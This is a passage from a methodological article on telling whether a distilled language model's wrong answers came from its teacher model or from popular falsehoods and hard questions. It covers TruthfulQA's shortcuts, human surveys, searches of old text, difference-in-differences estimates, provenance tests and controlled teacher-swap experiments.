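The original results are also useful because none of the models could have learned from ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Lin and colleagues compared the largest model from each of four families. On 25.2 percent of the questions, all four gave an answer that was both informative and false. If the models had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 17.9 percent. Human writing and question difficulty can therefore produce an excess of about 7 percentage points without any chatbot to learn from. These figures count every question that all four models failed, even if their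 false answers differed.

### TruthfulQA's later versions

Many developers came to use TruthfulQA as a multiple-choice test in which the model sees all the options at once. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple set of rules could in theory score 79.6 percent without seeing the questions. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of each other. If one option is that a song is about "smoking weed" and another is that it is about "smoking marijuana", both must be wrong because only one option can be correct.

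In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded to this flaw with a version that gives one true and one false answer per question. Models scored similarly on the old and new versions, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, probably performed close to human level. More capable models now generally score higher, reversing an earlier trend in which larger models did worse.

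The new version has its own shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. It picked out true answers 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the questions. The best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9 percent, but that came from a small model, Granite 3.3 8B, and is weak evidence about the strongest models. Another team trained a language model to use only the answers, and it reached 83 percent. Negative words were the most useful feature for the classifier, which is partly to be expected in a test of misconceptions, where the true answer is often "No".

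Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem. The six features did little better than chance on the remaining 476 pairs. They also wrote 131 new pairs on similar misconceptions, in which the *false* answer had the cautious, negative style. A classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on the full benchmark chose the true answer in only 26.7 percent of these pairs. Training on the cleaned set raised this to 45.0 percent. Two models that both favor cautious answers could likewise share mistakes that don't reflect what either has learned about the subject.

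Each question on a two-option test has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong always match, and their match is no evidence of inheritance. The original free-form questions avoid this problem.

Strong models now make few mistakes on TruthfulQA, and its questions have been public for years, so investigators also need newer tests. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 28 statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an average error rate of 44.8 percent for the models and 36.2 percent for the people. This comparison is hard to rely on because their error rates for people on each statement average only about 24 percent, and they publish no such breakdown for the models, which an investigator would need to see whether the models accepted the same myths.

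### Collect wrong answers from people

An investigator needs to know what proportion of ordinary people give each wrong answer. TruthfulQA's human baseline doesn't show this, because it comes from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access and got 94 percent right. The Spanish survey is more useful here than in its comparison with models. It found that 37.2 percent of respondents thought autism makes people react unpredictably, and 10.8 percent thought autistic children are naturally aggressive.

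School tests are a richer source, because they record which wrong answer each student chose. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected student answers to 3,202 four-option questions and put the same questions to Llama and Qwen models. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer about 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among the three wrong options.

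A shared wrong answer is weaker evidence of copying when people often choose that answer too. The smallest Qwen model chose the students' favourite distractor in 51.6 percent of its errors and their least favourite in 15.8 percent. If those rates held for unrelated models in general, and a student model copied its teacher half the time, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on the favourite distractor and 3.7 on the least favourite.

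Human answers are only a rough guide to $p$. Liu and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 between how often students chose a wrong option and the probability the models gave to its letter. Unrelated models, as used in the previous check, give a better estimate of $p$, and human answers can help interpret it. If unrelated models and people often give the same wrong answer, human writing is a good explanation. If unrelated models often give a wrong answer that people rarely give, the models may have a weakness that people lack, or they may have had the same teacher as the suspect models.

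People's accuracy can't replace their wrong answers as evidence of a common misconception, because a question can be hard for people even if few of them share a false belief about it. Models may also find such a question easy, as with the Dutch puzzles. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people got 76 percent of the mathematical and algorithmic questions right, and models got 98 percent.

People and models sometimes make the same mistake even though nobody would state it as a belief. A survey can catch such a mistake, but a search for written claims would miss it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked both people and models to complete short stories about everyday events. Both correctly had soup get warmer when someone turned on the stove, but they did much worse when the soup was just sitting on the table, where it should get colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine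 reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people's and models' errors fell into similar categories on 56 reasoning tasks. These categories are much broader than individual answers, so this is weak evidence that people and models would give the same wrong answer.

Language models can't be relied on to guess what people get wrong. In *The "Easy Trap"*, La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues (2026) tested 770 Indonesian undergraduates on basic arithmetic. Only 34.2 percent correctly divided 100 by a half, and common wrong answers were 50 and 100. Four AI systems rated the question's difficulty at about 12 out of 100 on average. They seem to have based their ratings on how early schools teach the material.

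Surveys from before late 2022 are the safest, because people can now learn a false claim from a chatbot or use a chatbot to answer the survey. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* raises the possibility that people used chatbots to produce some of its own human data. If some "human" answers came from models, an inherited error could look like a popular falsehood.

### Search text from before chatbots

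If a false claim was already common in writing before late 2022, a model could have learned it from that writing rather than from a chatbot's output. Researchers can search for the claim in large collections of older web text such as C4, OpenWebText and the Pile, which all came out by 2020. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a tool that counts exact phrases in collections of this size, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extended such searches to larger ones.

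*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes a careful way to count phrases. It counts each phrase with and without a capital letter, and with both straight and curly apostrophes, then adds the results. It compares rates, not raw counts, between pretraining text and data from later training because the datasets differ so much in size. The Pile has about 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and one collection of instruction data has about 0.65 billion, so a phrase that occurred 100 times in each would be nearly 600 times as concentrated in the instruction data. Instruction data often comes from a teacher model, so a difference like that would be a reason to look for one.

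A search can find the words of a false claim in text that doesn't make the claim. *HALoGEN* (2025) searched for nonexistent software packages that eight models had named. Depending on the model, 38 to 72 percent of the names appeared in the text searched. Many were real names of something else, such as a private file in someone's project or a function inside another package, and nobody had claimed that they were packages. A page that debunks a myth will also contain it, so someone has to read a sample of the results. If a search for the goldfish claim found 1,000 pages and 30 of a random 50 rejected it, about 400 pages would support it.

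The number of pages that repeat a myth also has to be compared with the number that give the correct answer, since 400 pages supporting the myth matter less if 40,000 answer the same question correctly. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that, when models took answers from a supplied passage, answers that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to be true.

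A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. People may have implied the claim or made it in other words, or the collection may be too small. If a phrase occurs 40 times in a model's 15 trillion training tokens, a sample the size of the Pile would contain it about once on average, and would miss it about 36 percent of the time. Few developers publish their training data, so investigators usually have to search a substitute, as *HALoGEN* did when it used C4 for the Llama models.

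Some claims have so little support in human writing that models are unlikely to have learned them there. *HALoGEN* asked three models about meetings between historical figures that never took place, and the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document. The models had probably made up the details, so the same detail from more than one model would be worth investigating.

### Use models that have read only old text

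A model trained entirely on old text can show whether human writing is enough to produce the mistake. Its output also reflects paraphrases and implications that a phrase search misses. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish model trained on text from before 1918, lists several such model families. TiMaGPT has versions with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT has one for every year from 1999 to 2024. GPT-J, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, is another good choice because it is openly available and trained on the Pile.

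If such a model gives the teacher's wrong answer, the student didn't need the teacher to learn it. If it doesn't, it may be too weak. TiMaGPT's models are only as large as the smallest GPT-2, and in TruthfulQA, larger models gave clear falsehoods where smaller ones gave vague answers. An investigator can test for this by asking the model about old, well-documented myths, because a model that doesn't repeat those can't be expected to repeat rarer ones.

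Much older cutoffs give a cleaner separation but cover fewer beliefs. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on text from before 1913. It could have learned that a broken mirror brings bad luck, but not that vaccines cause autism. They also trained it to follow instructions using only vocabulary from historical documents. Old words can still express a modern idea, so testing the version from before that stage is safer. That version only continues text, so a tester has to compare the probabilities it gives to different endings of a sentence instead of asking it a question.

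A falsehood believed mostly in one country can provide a similar contrast. Many South Koreans have believed that an electric fan left running in a closed room can kill a sleeping person, and few people elsewhere share the belief. Two models trained mostly on Korean text might both repeat it because they learned it from that text. If two models trained mostly on Finnish text both repeated it, a common teacher would be a more plausible explanation. The comparison depends on the language of the training text, not the language of the question, because a model trained on many languages can answer a Finnish question with something it learned in Korean. Most large models are trained on many languages, so this is usually the weakest of these checks.

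The possible causes lead to different predictions:

| Test | Popular falsehood | Failure to learn | Inherited error that people don't make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased question | Same wrong answer | Answer often changes | Same wrong answer |
| Models without the same teacher | Often the same wrong answer | Usually various wrong answers | Rarely the same wrong answer |
| People's answers | Common | Usually rare | Rare |
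| Text from before late 2022 | Supports the claim | Little or no support | Little or no support |
| Models trained only on old text | Same wrong answer, if strong enough | Usually various wrong answers | Rarely the same wrong answer |
| Models trained where few people believe it | Less common | No clear difference | Still common among the teacher's students |

If a false claim appears in neither surveys nor old text, it is less likely to be a popular falsehood. The models may have either inherited the error or failed to learn the right answer, and surveys and old text can't distinguish between the two. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether models with other teachers give the same wrong answer.

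### When a teacher strengthens a popular falsehood

If a popular falsehood appears in both the human writing and the teacher's text that a student model was trained on, the investigator has to estimate how much the teacher's text added to the student's tendency to repeat it.

The closest evidence comes from models that train on their own output. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train six open models to answer factual questions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training also reinforced any false claims in the reasoning that led to a correct answer. The researchers turned these claims into multiple-choice questions and tested the models on them throughout training.

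After false claims first appeared in rewarded reasoning, the models chose them 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The rise was 0.17 points for false claims on questions left out of the training. Even when the models had immediately retracted a claim, they learned it almost as well as the others. The comparison with held-out claims makes this good evidence that training on a model's text can strengthen a false belief. However, Atmakuru and Goyal did not select for popular falsehoods, and a student that imitates a teacher's text learns differently, so the size of the effect may not be the same for popular falsehoods learned by imitation.

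An example shows why the teacher's contribution matters. A teacher gives 200 wrong answers. Of these, 120 are popular falsehoods that the student would repeat half the time without the teacher, and 80 are arbitrary errors that it would almost never make on its own. If training makes the student copy half of the teacher's answers, the expected results are:

| Type of error | Matches without the teacher | Matches with the teacher | Added by the teacher |
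|---|---|---|---|
| 120 popular falsehoods | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 80 arbitrary errors | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 130 | 70 |

The correct method keeps both the popular falsehoods and the other errors, then subtracts the matches expected without the teacher, which leaves the 70 errors that the teacher added. Counting every match as inherited would give 130, while deleting every popular falsehood would give 40 and miss 30 of the errors that the teacher added.

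The estimate for the popular falsehoods is less certain because it depends on a large baseline, the share the student would have repeated on its own. If that share were actually 60 percent, the teacher would have added only 18 of the 90 matches. The student would make almost none of the arbitrary errors on its own, so their estimate has little room for this kind of mistake. It therefore makes sense to report the two groups separately, using the arbitrary errors as the main evidence that inheritance took place and the popular falsehoods to help estimate its extent. Experiments that train students on different teachers can measure the baseline directly.

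Removing popular falsehoods also becomes riskier as models write more of what people read. A false claim that began in a chatbot's answer can spread to web pages and then to people, who repeat it in surveys. An investigator who removed every falsehood that people repeat in 2026 would remove some errors that came from a model.

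## Compare with earlier versions and unrelated models

Tempting distractors and popular falsehoods may not explain all the matching wrong answers. The next check is whether the student's answers became more like the suspected teacher's after the suspected training data became available, and whether unrelated models' answers changed in the same way. This check doesn't require retraining the student.

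### Measuring the change

Suppose a teacher gives 400 wrong answers on the cleaned questions. The investigator puts those 400 questions to the student, to its reference checkpoint, and to earlier and later versions of several unrelated models of similar accuracy. The table shows how often each gave the teacher's wrong answer:

| | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 15% | 31% | +16 points |
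| Unrelated models, on average | 16% | 22% | +6 points |

A before-and-after comparison uses only the student's row, in which the match rate rises 16 points. It assumes the rate would have stayed at 15 percent without the teacher's text. This is often wrong, because developers change many things between versions. The student may have trained on new web pages or become more accurate, and accurate models tend to agree more often when they are wrong.

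Comparing only the later versions gives an excess of 9 points. Attributing that excess to the teacher's text assumes that, without the text, the student would match the teacher as often as the unrelated models do. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since a student built by the teacher's developer, for instance, may have agreed with the teacher more than other models did from the start.

A difference in differences combines the two comparisons. If $m_S$ is the student's match rate and $m_U$ the average for unrelated models,

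$$\hat\tau=\big(m_S^{\text{later}}-m_S^{\text{earlier}}\big)-\big(m_U^{\text{later}}-m_U^{\text{earlier}}\big)$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is 16 − 6 = 10 points, or 40 of the 400 answers. The subtraction removes any constant tendency of the student to agree with the teacher and any trend that affects all the models equally. It assumes parallel trends, meaning the student's match rate would otherwise have risen by the same 6 points. If the student went from a base model to an instruction-tuned one, while the unrelated models were instruction-tuned all along, some of the 10 points could come from instruction tuning in general.

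All these rates are out of the teacher's 400 wrong answers, including those on questions the student gets right. Using only the questions that both models get wrong would be misleading, because a student that improves stops failing the easier ones. The questions it still fails may have more tempting distractors, so the match rate could rise without any copying.

An investigator can partly test for parallel trends if two checkpoints of the student exist from before the suspected data. The student's match rate should have changed between them about as much as the unrelated models' did. The investigator can also replace the teacher with a model that the student did not learn from. If the student's matches with that model rose by 10 points as well, the student has probably changed in some general way. Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 as the replacement when they trained a student on Claude's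 actions.

The number of unrelated models limits how strong the result can be. If the student's match rate rose more than those of 19 unrelated models, it had a 1 in 20 chance of coming first by luck, assuming it was otherwise comparable to them. Asking thousands more questions would measure each rise more precisely but would not lower that chance.

### Scoring the teacher's text

Strong models make few mistakes, so there may be little to count. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use everything a candidate teacher writes, right or wrong. They measure how much more predictable its text is to the student than to the reference checkpoint. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's response $y$, the score is

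$$f=\ell_R(x,y)-\ell_S(x,y)$$

where $R$ is the reference checkpoint, $S$ is the student, and $\ell$ is a model's loss, the average negative log-probability it gives to each token. A lower loss means the text is more predictable to that model.

Suppose teacher A's responses have a loss of 1.20 under the reference checkpoint and 0.90 under the student, while teacher B's have losses of 0.60 and 0.50. The loss falls by 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, so A has the higher score. Ranking the teachers by raw likelihood under the student would put B first, but B's text was already easy to predict for the earlier version.

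The margin between the two scores, 0.20, is also a difference in differences. It compares the student's change towards one teacher with its change towards another, so it cancels any improvement that makes all text equally predictable, but not a change that brings the student closer to A's style for some other reason.

To test the method on known cases, Rawat and colleagues took four small base models and trained copies of each on text from one of three teachers (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B), using two sets of mostly mathematical prompts. This gave 24 distilled students, each trained on about 1,000 examples, and they kept the 19 that had improved on two mathematics tests. For each student, they then used prompts it had not trained on to score text from the three teachers and from Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of the students.

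The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Raw likelihood identified it for only 2, which is worse than guessing among four candidates. The method also worked with programming prompts instead of mathematical ones. For one small student, it ranked the right teacher first after only 32 training examples.

The choice of reference checkpoint can reverse the result. When Rawat and colleagues tested students built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and taught by GPT-OSS-120B, they identified the teacher every time with an instruction-tuned reference and never with a base model. This is probably because the students were already instruction-tuned before they trained on GPT-OSS's text, so a comparison with the base model mixes the two changes.

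Hidden instructions also make a student's teacher harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a special template that changed its style, trained four students on its responses, and then tried to identify the teacher without using the template. They succeeded for two of the four students. This slightly overstates their success, because they had two rules for choosing the teacher and reported the better one. When they showed each candidate teacher a few of the student's responses to imitate, the number rose to three.

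Seven models outside the laboratory gave a more realistic test. All had trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, six of them officially. The method picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven when it used R1's reasoning and final answers, but for none when it used only the final answers. This seriously limits its use on closed models that show users only a summary of their reasoning. The method also needs the probabilities that the student and the reference checkpoint assign to text the investigator chooses, and companies that expose only a model's output don't provide them.

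### Deciding whether there was a teacher at all

Identifying the teacher is easier when it is known to be among the candidates. Some candidate always ranks first, even when the student learned from none of them, so Rawat and colleagues also tested whether a large enough margin shows that distillation took place.

This worked less well. They set the threshold using some students and applied it to others, and detected distillation in 13 of the 19. They detected it in all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, which write out their reasoning, but in only one of Llama's seven. They then removed the true teacher from the candidates to test whether the method would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It made no such errors when other students of the true teacher had been used to set the threshold, but made 5 in 19 cases when none had. An investigator who suspects a new teacher usually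 has no known students of that teacher to set the threshold with.

One remedy is to train comparison models, some on the suspected teacher's text and some not, to learn what scores to expect. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, did this with one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects built from Llama-3.2-3B. They identified every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2 percent, though they describe the study as preliminary. Companies can also search their own account records, as Anthropic described in its February 2026 report on large-scale distillation of Claude.

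Very small p-values can give a false sense of certainty. For individual students, Rawat and colleagues report values down to about $10^{-121}$ for how often the true teacher came first. These values show that a fresh set of prompts would almost certainly put the same teacher first, but they don't rule out other reasons why it came first.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. The strongest evidence concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its predecessor, QwQ-32B-Preview, came out in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March 2025. With the predecessor as the reference checkpoint, R1 ranked well ahead of the other candidates on both sets of prompts. The release dates are consistent with that result, and the predecessor is a good reference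 for QwQ-32B.

Even so, QwQ-32B might have become more like R1 partly because its developers were training it to reason at length, as R1 does. Comparing it with other models that learned to reason in the same months, but without R1's text, would help separate the effect of this training from any effect of R1's text.

QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the possible teachers for DeepSeek-R1 when the reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is much smaller and older. As a second test, Rawat and colleagues used the fact that o1 produces unusual typographic characters more often than most models. They compared the score for o1's text as written with the score after replacing those characters with codes. The gap was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four models they had trained on o1's text and at most 0.04 for models with no expected link to o1. R1's gap was 13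 times as large as that of any model known to have been trained on o1's text, which may be largely due to the old reference model, since it could have been bad at predicting such characters.

GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI, had no suitable earlier version. Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, from 2019, instead and found that R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. Both may have learned from o1, which is a natural teacher for GPT-OSS because it is also an OpenAI model. o1 ranked low, but its full reasoning is hidden, which lowers its score. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion highly uncertain. The result is best read as an example of what happens without a proper reference checkpoint.

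### Checking for shared weights

Two models can also make the same mistakes because one began as a copy of the other. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test for this using only the models' output. They give a suspected parent and child the same short random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They repeat this with the child and each of a set of control models, and conclude that the child derives from the parent only if the parent matches it significantly more often than every control does.

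For example, if the parent matches the child on 45 percent of 1,000 prompts and the closest control matches the child on 35 percent, the gap is about 4.6 standard errors. The test also corrects for the number of controls.

Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections with over 600 models in total. Of the pairs that the test flagged, 90 to 95 percent were parent and child, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. But as they added prompts, a smaller proportion of the flagged pairs were correct, because the test also detected small similarities between models that were not parent and child.

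The controls strongly affected how many accusations were correct. With only four randomly chosen controls, about 55 percent were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10 percent in a more varied collection. Two unrelated programming models will look like parent and child if all the controls are general-purpose models.

Comparing outputs can mislead even with good controls. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than two independently trained models did. They compare the models' weights instead.

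Their test relies on the internal units in certain layers of a model having no natural order. A developer could swap unit 17 with unit 900, along with their connections, and the model would behave exactly as before. Two models that started from separate random weights would therefore use the same unit for the same job only by chance. If unit 17 in one model closely resembles unit 17 in the other, and the same holds for thousands of other units, the two models almost certainly share a starting point. To get a p-value, the test compares the similarity in the actual order with the similarity after random reorderings.

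Zhu and colleagues applied this test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and found all 69 related pairs. They also linked Llama 2 to a descendant trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A more flexible version of the test identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Under that definition, though, a student that starts from its own random weights and trains on a teacher's text is independent of the teacher, so the test can't detect distillation. It can help rule out related weights as the reason two models make the same mistakes. If the models share many unusual mistakes but their weights are unrelated, the mistakes must have come through training, most likely from a teacher's text or from other text that both models saw. If their weights are related, the mistakes may date from before the models separated.

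### Why a random training order gives a valid test

All the comparisons with control models depend on choosing the right controls. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence by using the order of the training examples, which developers already randomise.

Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. A developer that recorded the training order can take a sample of examples and check whether the suspected model assigns higher probability to the later ones. A model built from the developer's model should show this pattern because it retains traces of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues measure the pattern as a rank correlation between each example's position in the training order and its probability under the suspected model.

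To get a p-value for the correlation, one can shuffle the positions at random 999 times, recalculating the correlation each time. If the suspected model has no connection to the training run, the real order is just one more random order for that model. The real correlation is equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks, so it comes first with a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000.

Whatever the suspected model trained on, popular falsehoods, shared data and question difficulty can't produce false alarms above the chosen rate. The model may have trained on the same web pages and find some much easier than others, but the shuffle set the training order without regard to how easy the pages were. The test therefore needs no unrelated models to set a baseline. Kuditipudi and colleagues do use one to subtract the natural difficulty of each passage, which makes the test more sensitive. The false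 alarm rate stays valid as long as this extra model is independent of the training order.

Researchers tested 41 models that others had built from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training order is public. The test's p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The correlations with training order were typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needed 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo models. It also showed that one Pythia model, publicly listed as trained on data without duplicates, had almost certainly trained on the version with them.

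A variant tests a piece of text instead of a model. It repeats the last part of the training run with the examples in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and two retrained models for comparison, the median p-value was about 0.001. The test could help an investigator who has a student's synthetic training data but doesn't know which model wrote it.

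The guarantee covers only a connection to the training run. In principle, a student trained on text from the developer's model is also connected to that run. But all 41 models in the experiments started from the developer's model's weights, so the results don't show whether the traces remain after distillation. The guarantee also doesn't cover counts of matching mistakes, because nobody chose at random which questions the teacher would get wrong.

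### When unrelated models share a hidden teacher

Few recent models are certain to be free of other models' text. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, 2026) used an AI agent to search papers, model descriptions and code for everything that had contributed to Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. They found 1,060 dependencies that a language model could verify against the sources, in chains up to eight steps long. The developers had not known about some of them. The search covered only declared links, so the true number is probably higher.

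The same few model families appeared repeatedly. Alibaba's Qwen models had contributed directly to the training of 167 other models and datasets, and Meta's Llama models to 157. Links through data were far more common than links through weights. In the largest set of verified dependencies, something upstream had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data in 350 cases, and one model had started from another's weights in 28.

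These links are easy to miss. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant, names OpenAI's models as the source of its training data. But Adhikesaven and colleagues followed a reference in the paper's appendix to another system, whose code used Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An investigator could easily have picked DR Tulu as an unrelated model for a study of mistakes inherited from Claude.

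A model is much more likely to pass on its errors when it generates another model's training answers than when it helps filter the training data. SmolLM3, for example, trained on mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier that had learned from Llama 3's ratings of such pages. Llama 3 therefore influenced which pages SmolLM3 saw, but it didn't write them.

Inheritance usually looks smaller than it is when some of the supposedly unrelated models also learned from the teacher. Suppose truly unrelated models give the teacher's wrong answer 20 percent of the time and the student gives it 32 percent of the time, an excess of 12 points. If half of the comparison models also learned from the teacher and match it 32 percent of the time, the baseline rises to 26 percent and the apparent excess falls to 6 points. In general, if a proportion $h$ of the comparison models inherited as much as the student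 did, the estimate is $(1-h)$ times the true excess. Nikolić and colleagues describe the same bias in their test, where controls derived from the suspected parent hide real descendants. Estimating item difficulty from models that inherited the same errors causes a similar distortion.

A difference in differences mostly corrects for comparison models that learned from the teacher before their earlier versions came out, because their match rates were already high at the start. If they learned from it between the two versions, their match rates rise along with the student's and hide part of the effect. A reference checkpoint that had already trained on some of the teacher's text also hides part of the effect, because the comparison then measures only what the student inherited afterwards.

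An excess over a contaminated baseline is therefore stronger evidence of inheritance than it looks, while finding no excess is only weak evidence against it. The bias can go the other way when the question is *which* model was the teacher. If a third model taught both the student and the suspected teacher, but none of the comparison models, the student will match the suspect more often even though neither learned from the other.

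The investigator should choose comparison models by their documented ancestry before looking at their answers, and report each one's match rate as well as the average. Some models match the teacher more often by chance or because they have similar strengths, so dropping the models that match most often would lower the baseline and exaggerate the excess.

### Tracing one mistake

Proof that a student trained on a teacher's text doesn't show that a particular mistake came from that text. A student might learn mathematics from a teacher and share its wrong date for a battle because both trained on the same history website. The methods in this section mostly detect a general resemblance, which can appear long before the student has picked up many of the teacher's errors. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after 32 examples, but 32 worked answers to mathematical problems would teach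 a student few historical dates.

A student model's style alone may be enough to identify its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, found that overlapping words and phrases did not reliably identify a student's teacher, but that students copied their teachers' preferred patterns of parts of speech. A student can learn these patterns without learning any false facts from its teacher.

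In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare the probability of each sentence a distilled student wrote under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. If the teacher's probability is much higher than the original student's, they attribute the sentence to the teacher. If the teacher's and original student's probabilities are similar but the distilled student's is different, usually higher, they class the sentence as boosted by distillation.

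In three openly available distilled models, these two types together made up more than 70 percent of sentences on average. In two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, boosted sentences were more common in wrong responses than in right ones. Distillation may therefore strengthen a bad habit the student already had, and an investigator could mistake that habit for one learned from the teacher.

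The same comparison works for a wrong answer. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong date 70 percent of the time, and the student gives it 5 percent of the time before training on the teacher's text and 60 percent afterwards. That rise fits inheritance well. If the student had already given the date 50 percent of the time, training added at most 10 points. In either case, the date could have come from another new source, so it helps to check whether unrelated models also began giving it over the same period.

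When the training data are available, the investigator can search them for the mistake and compare how often it occurs in the synthetic text and in the rest of the data. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. Google researchers trained large models on web text in languages that had few existing translations, then used these models' translations to train smaller student models. The students often produced US slang, some of it offensive, instead of Nigerian Pidgin, and Danish instead of Kalaallisut, the main language of Greenland.

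Bapna and colleagues built filters for these errors and ran them on both the web text that had trained the teacher and the synthetic text that had trained the students. The table shows how much text the filters removed:

| Language | Original web text | Teacher's translations of clean English | Teacher's translations of noisy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 8% | 20% | Not given |
| Kalaallisut | 14% | 18% | 30% |
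| Sanskrit | 13% | 16% | 37% |

The web text already contained the errors, and the teacher's output contained more of them. The difference was much larger for Japanese-to-English translation, where one stray Amharic phrase made up 0.0004 percent of the original data and 1 percent of the synthetic data, about 2,500 times as much. A student trained on the synthetic text would be far more likely to learn that phrase from the teacher than from the web.

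This compares the teacher's training data with the students', which isn't quite the same as comparing two parts of one student's data. Bapna and colleagues also point out that the two sets covered different kinds of text, which could explain some of the increase. The Sanskrit figures support that concern, since switching from clean to noisy English raised the rate by 21 points, while the web text and the clean translations differed by only 3. A fairer test would compare synthetic and human-written text on the same subjects and count one specific mistake in each.

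## Test inheritance by training models under controlled conditions

Comparing existing models works only if some of them differ mainly in whether they learned from the suspected teacher, and such models are hard to find. An investigator who can train models can create them instead, choosing which teacher's answers each student is trained on.

### The basic experiment

The investigator trains copies of one student model on the same set of questions in four ways, called arms. The first copy trains on human answers, the second on teacher A's answers, the third on teacher B's answers, and the fourth on A's answers with the errors corrected. The starting weights, amount of text and training settings are the same in every arm.

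Before training, the investigator lists A's specific errors, which are wrong answers that A gives and B doesn't. If $r_A$ is the proportion of these errors that students repeat after training on A's answers, and $r_B$ the proportion after training on B's, the effect of inheritance is

$$r_A-r_B$$

Suppose A has 300 specific errors and its students repeat 21 percent of them. The other arms might give these results:

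| Comparison arm | A's errors repeated | Difference from 21% | Rival causes that the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 12% | 9 points | Hard questions, tempting distractors, and falsehoods or leaked answers that the student already knew |
| Teacher B | 13% | 8 points | The same causes, and the general effects of training on a model's answers |
| A's answers, corrected | 14% | 7 points | The same causes, and A's style and other knowledge |

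The effect is 8 points, or 24 errors. Correcting A's answers removes 7 of the 8 points, so most of the effect came from the wrong statements. The last point could be due to chance or to something else in A's text.

If A is a weaker teacher than B, A's students may make more mistakes of every kind, including some of A's. Researchers can check for this in the same runs. If students inherit errors, B's specific errors should be more common among B's students than among A's, whichever teacher is stronger. The best choice for B is a copy of A without the errors, because the two then differ in little else.

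Distillation can cause mistakes that the teacher doesn't make, so counting every new mistake a student makes after distillation would exaggerate inheritance. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined students that failed questions they had answered correctly before training on a teacher. Some had reached the right answer, started to recheck it and switched to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same partial answer, it stayed correct 89 to 95 percent of the time.

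### Swapping teachers in particle physics

One of the clearest teacher-swap experiments comes from particle physics. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce sprays of particles called jets, and a jet tagger is a model that identifies those from top quarks. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small students without a teacher and then with each of six teachers, using the same distillation settings for all 30 pairs. With a teacher, the students learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities.

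The researchers then counted false positives, ordinary jets that a model accepted as top-quark jets. They set each model's threshold to accept half of the real top-quark jets. Otherwise, a student that accepted more jets would have shared more false positives with any teacher.

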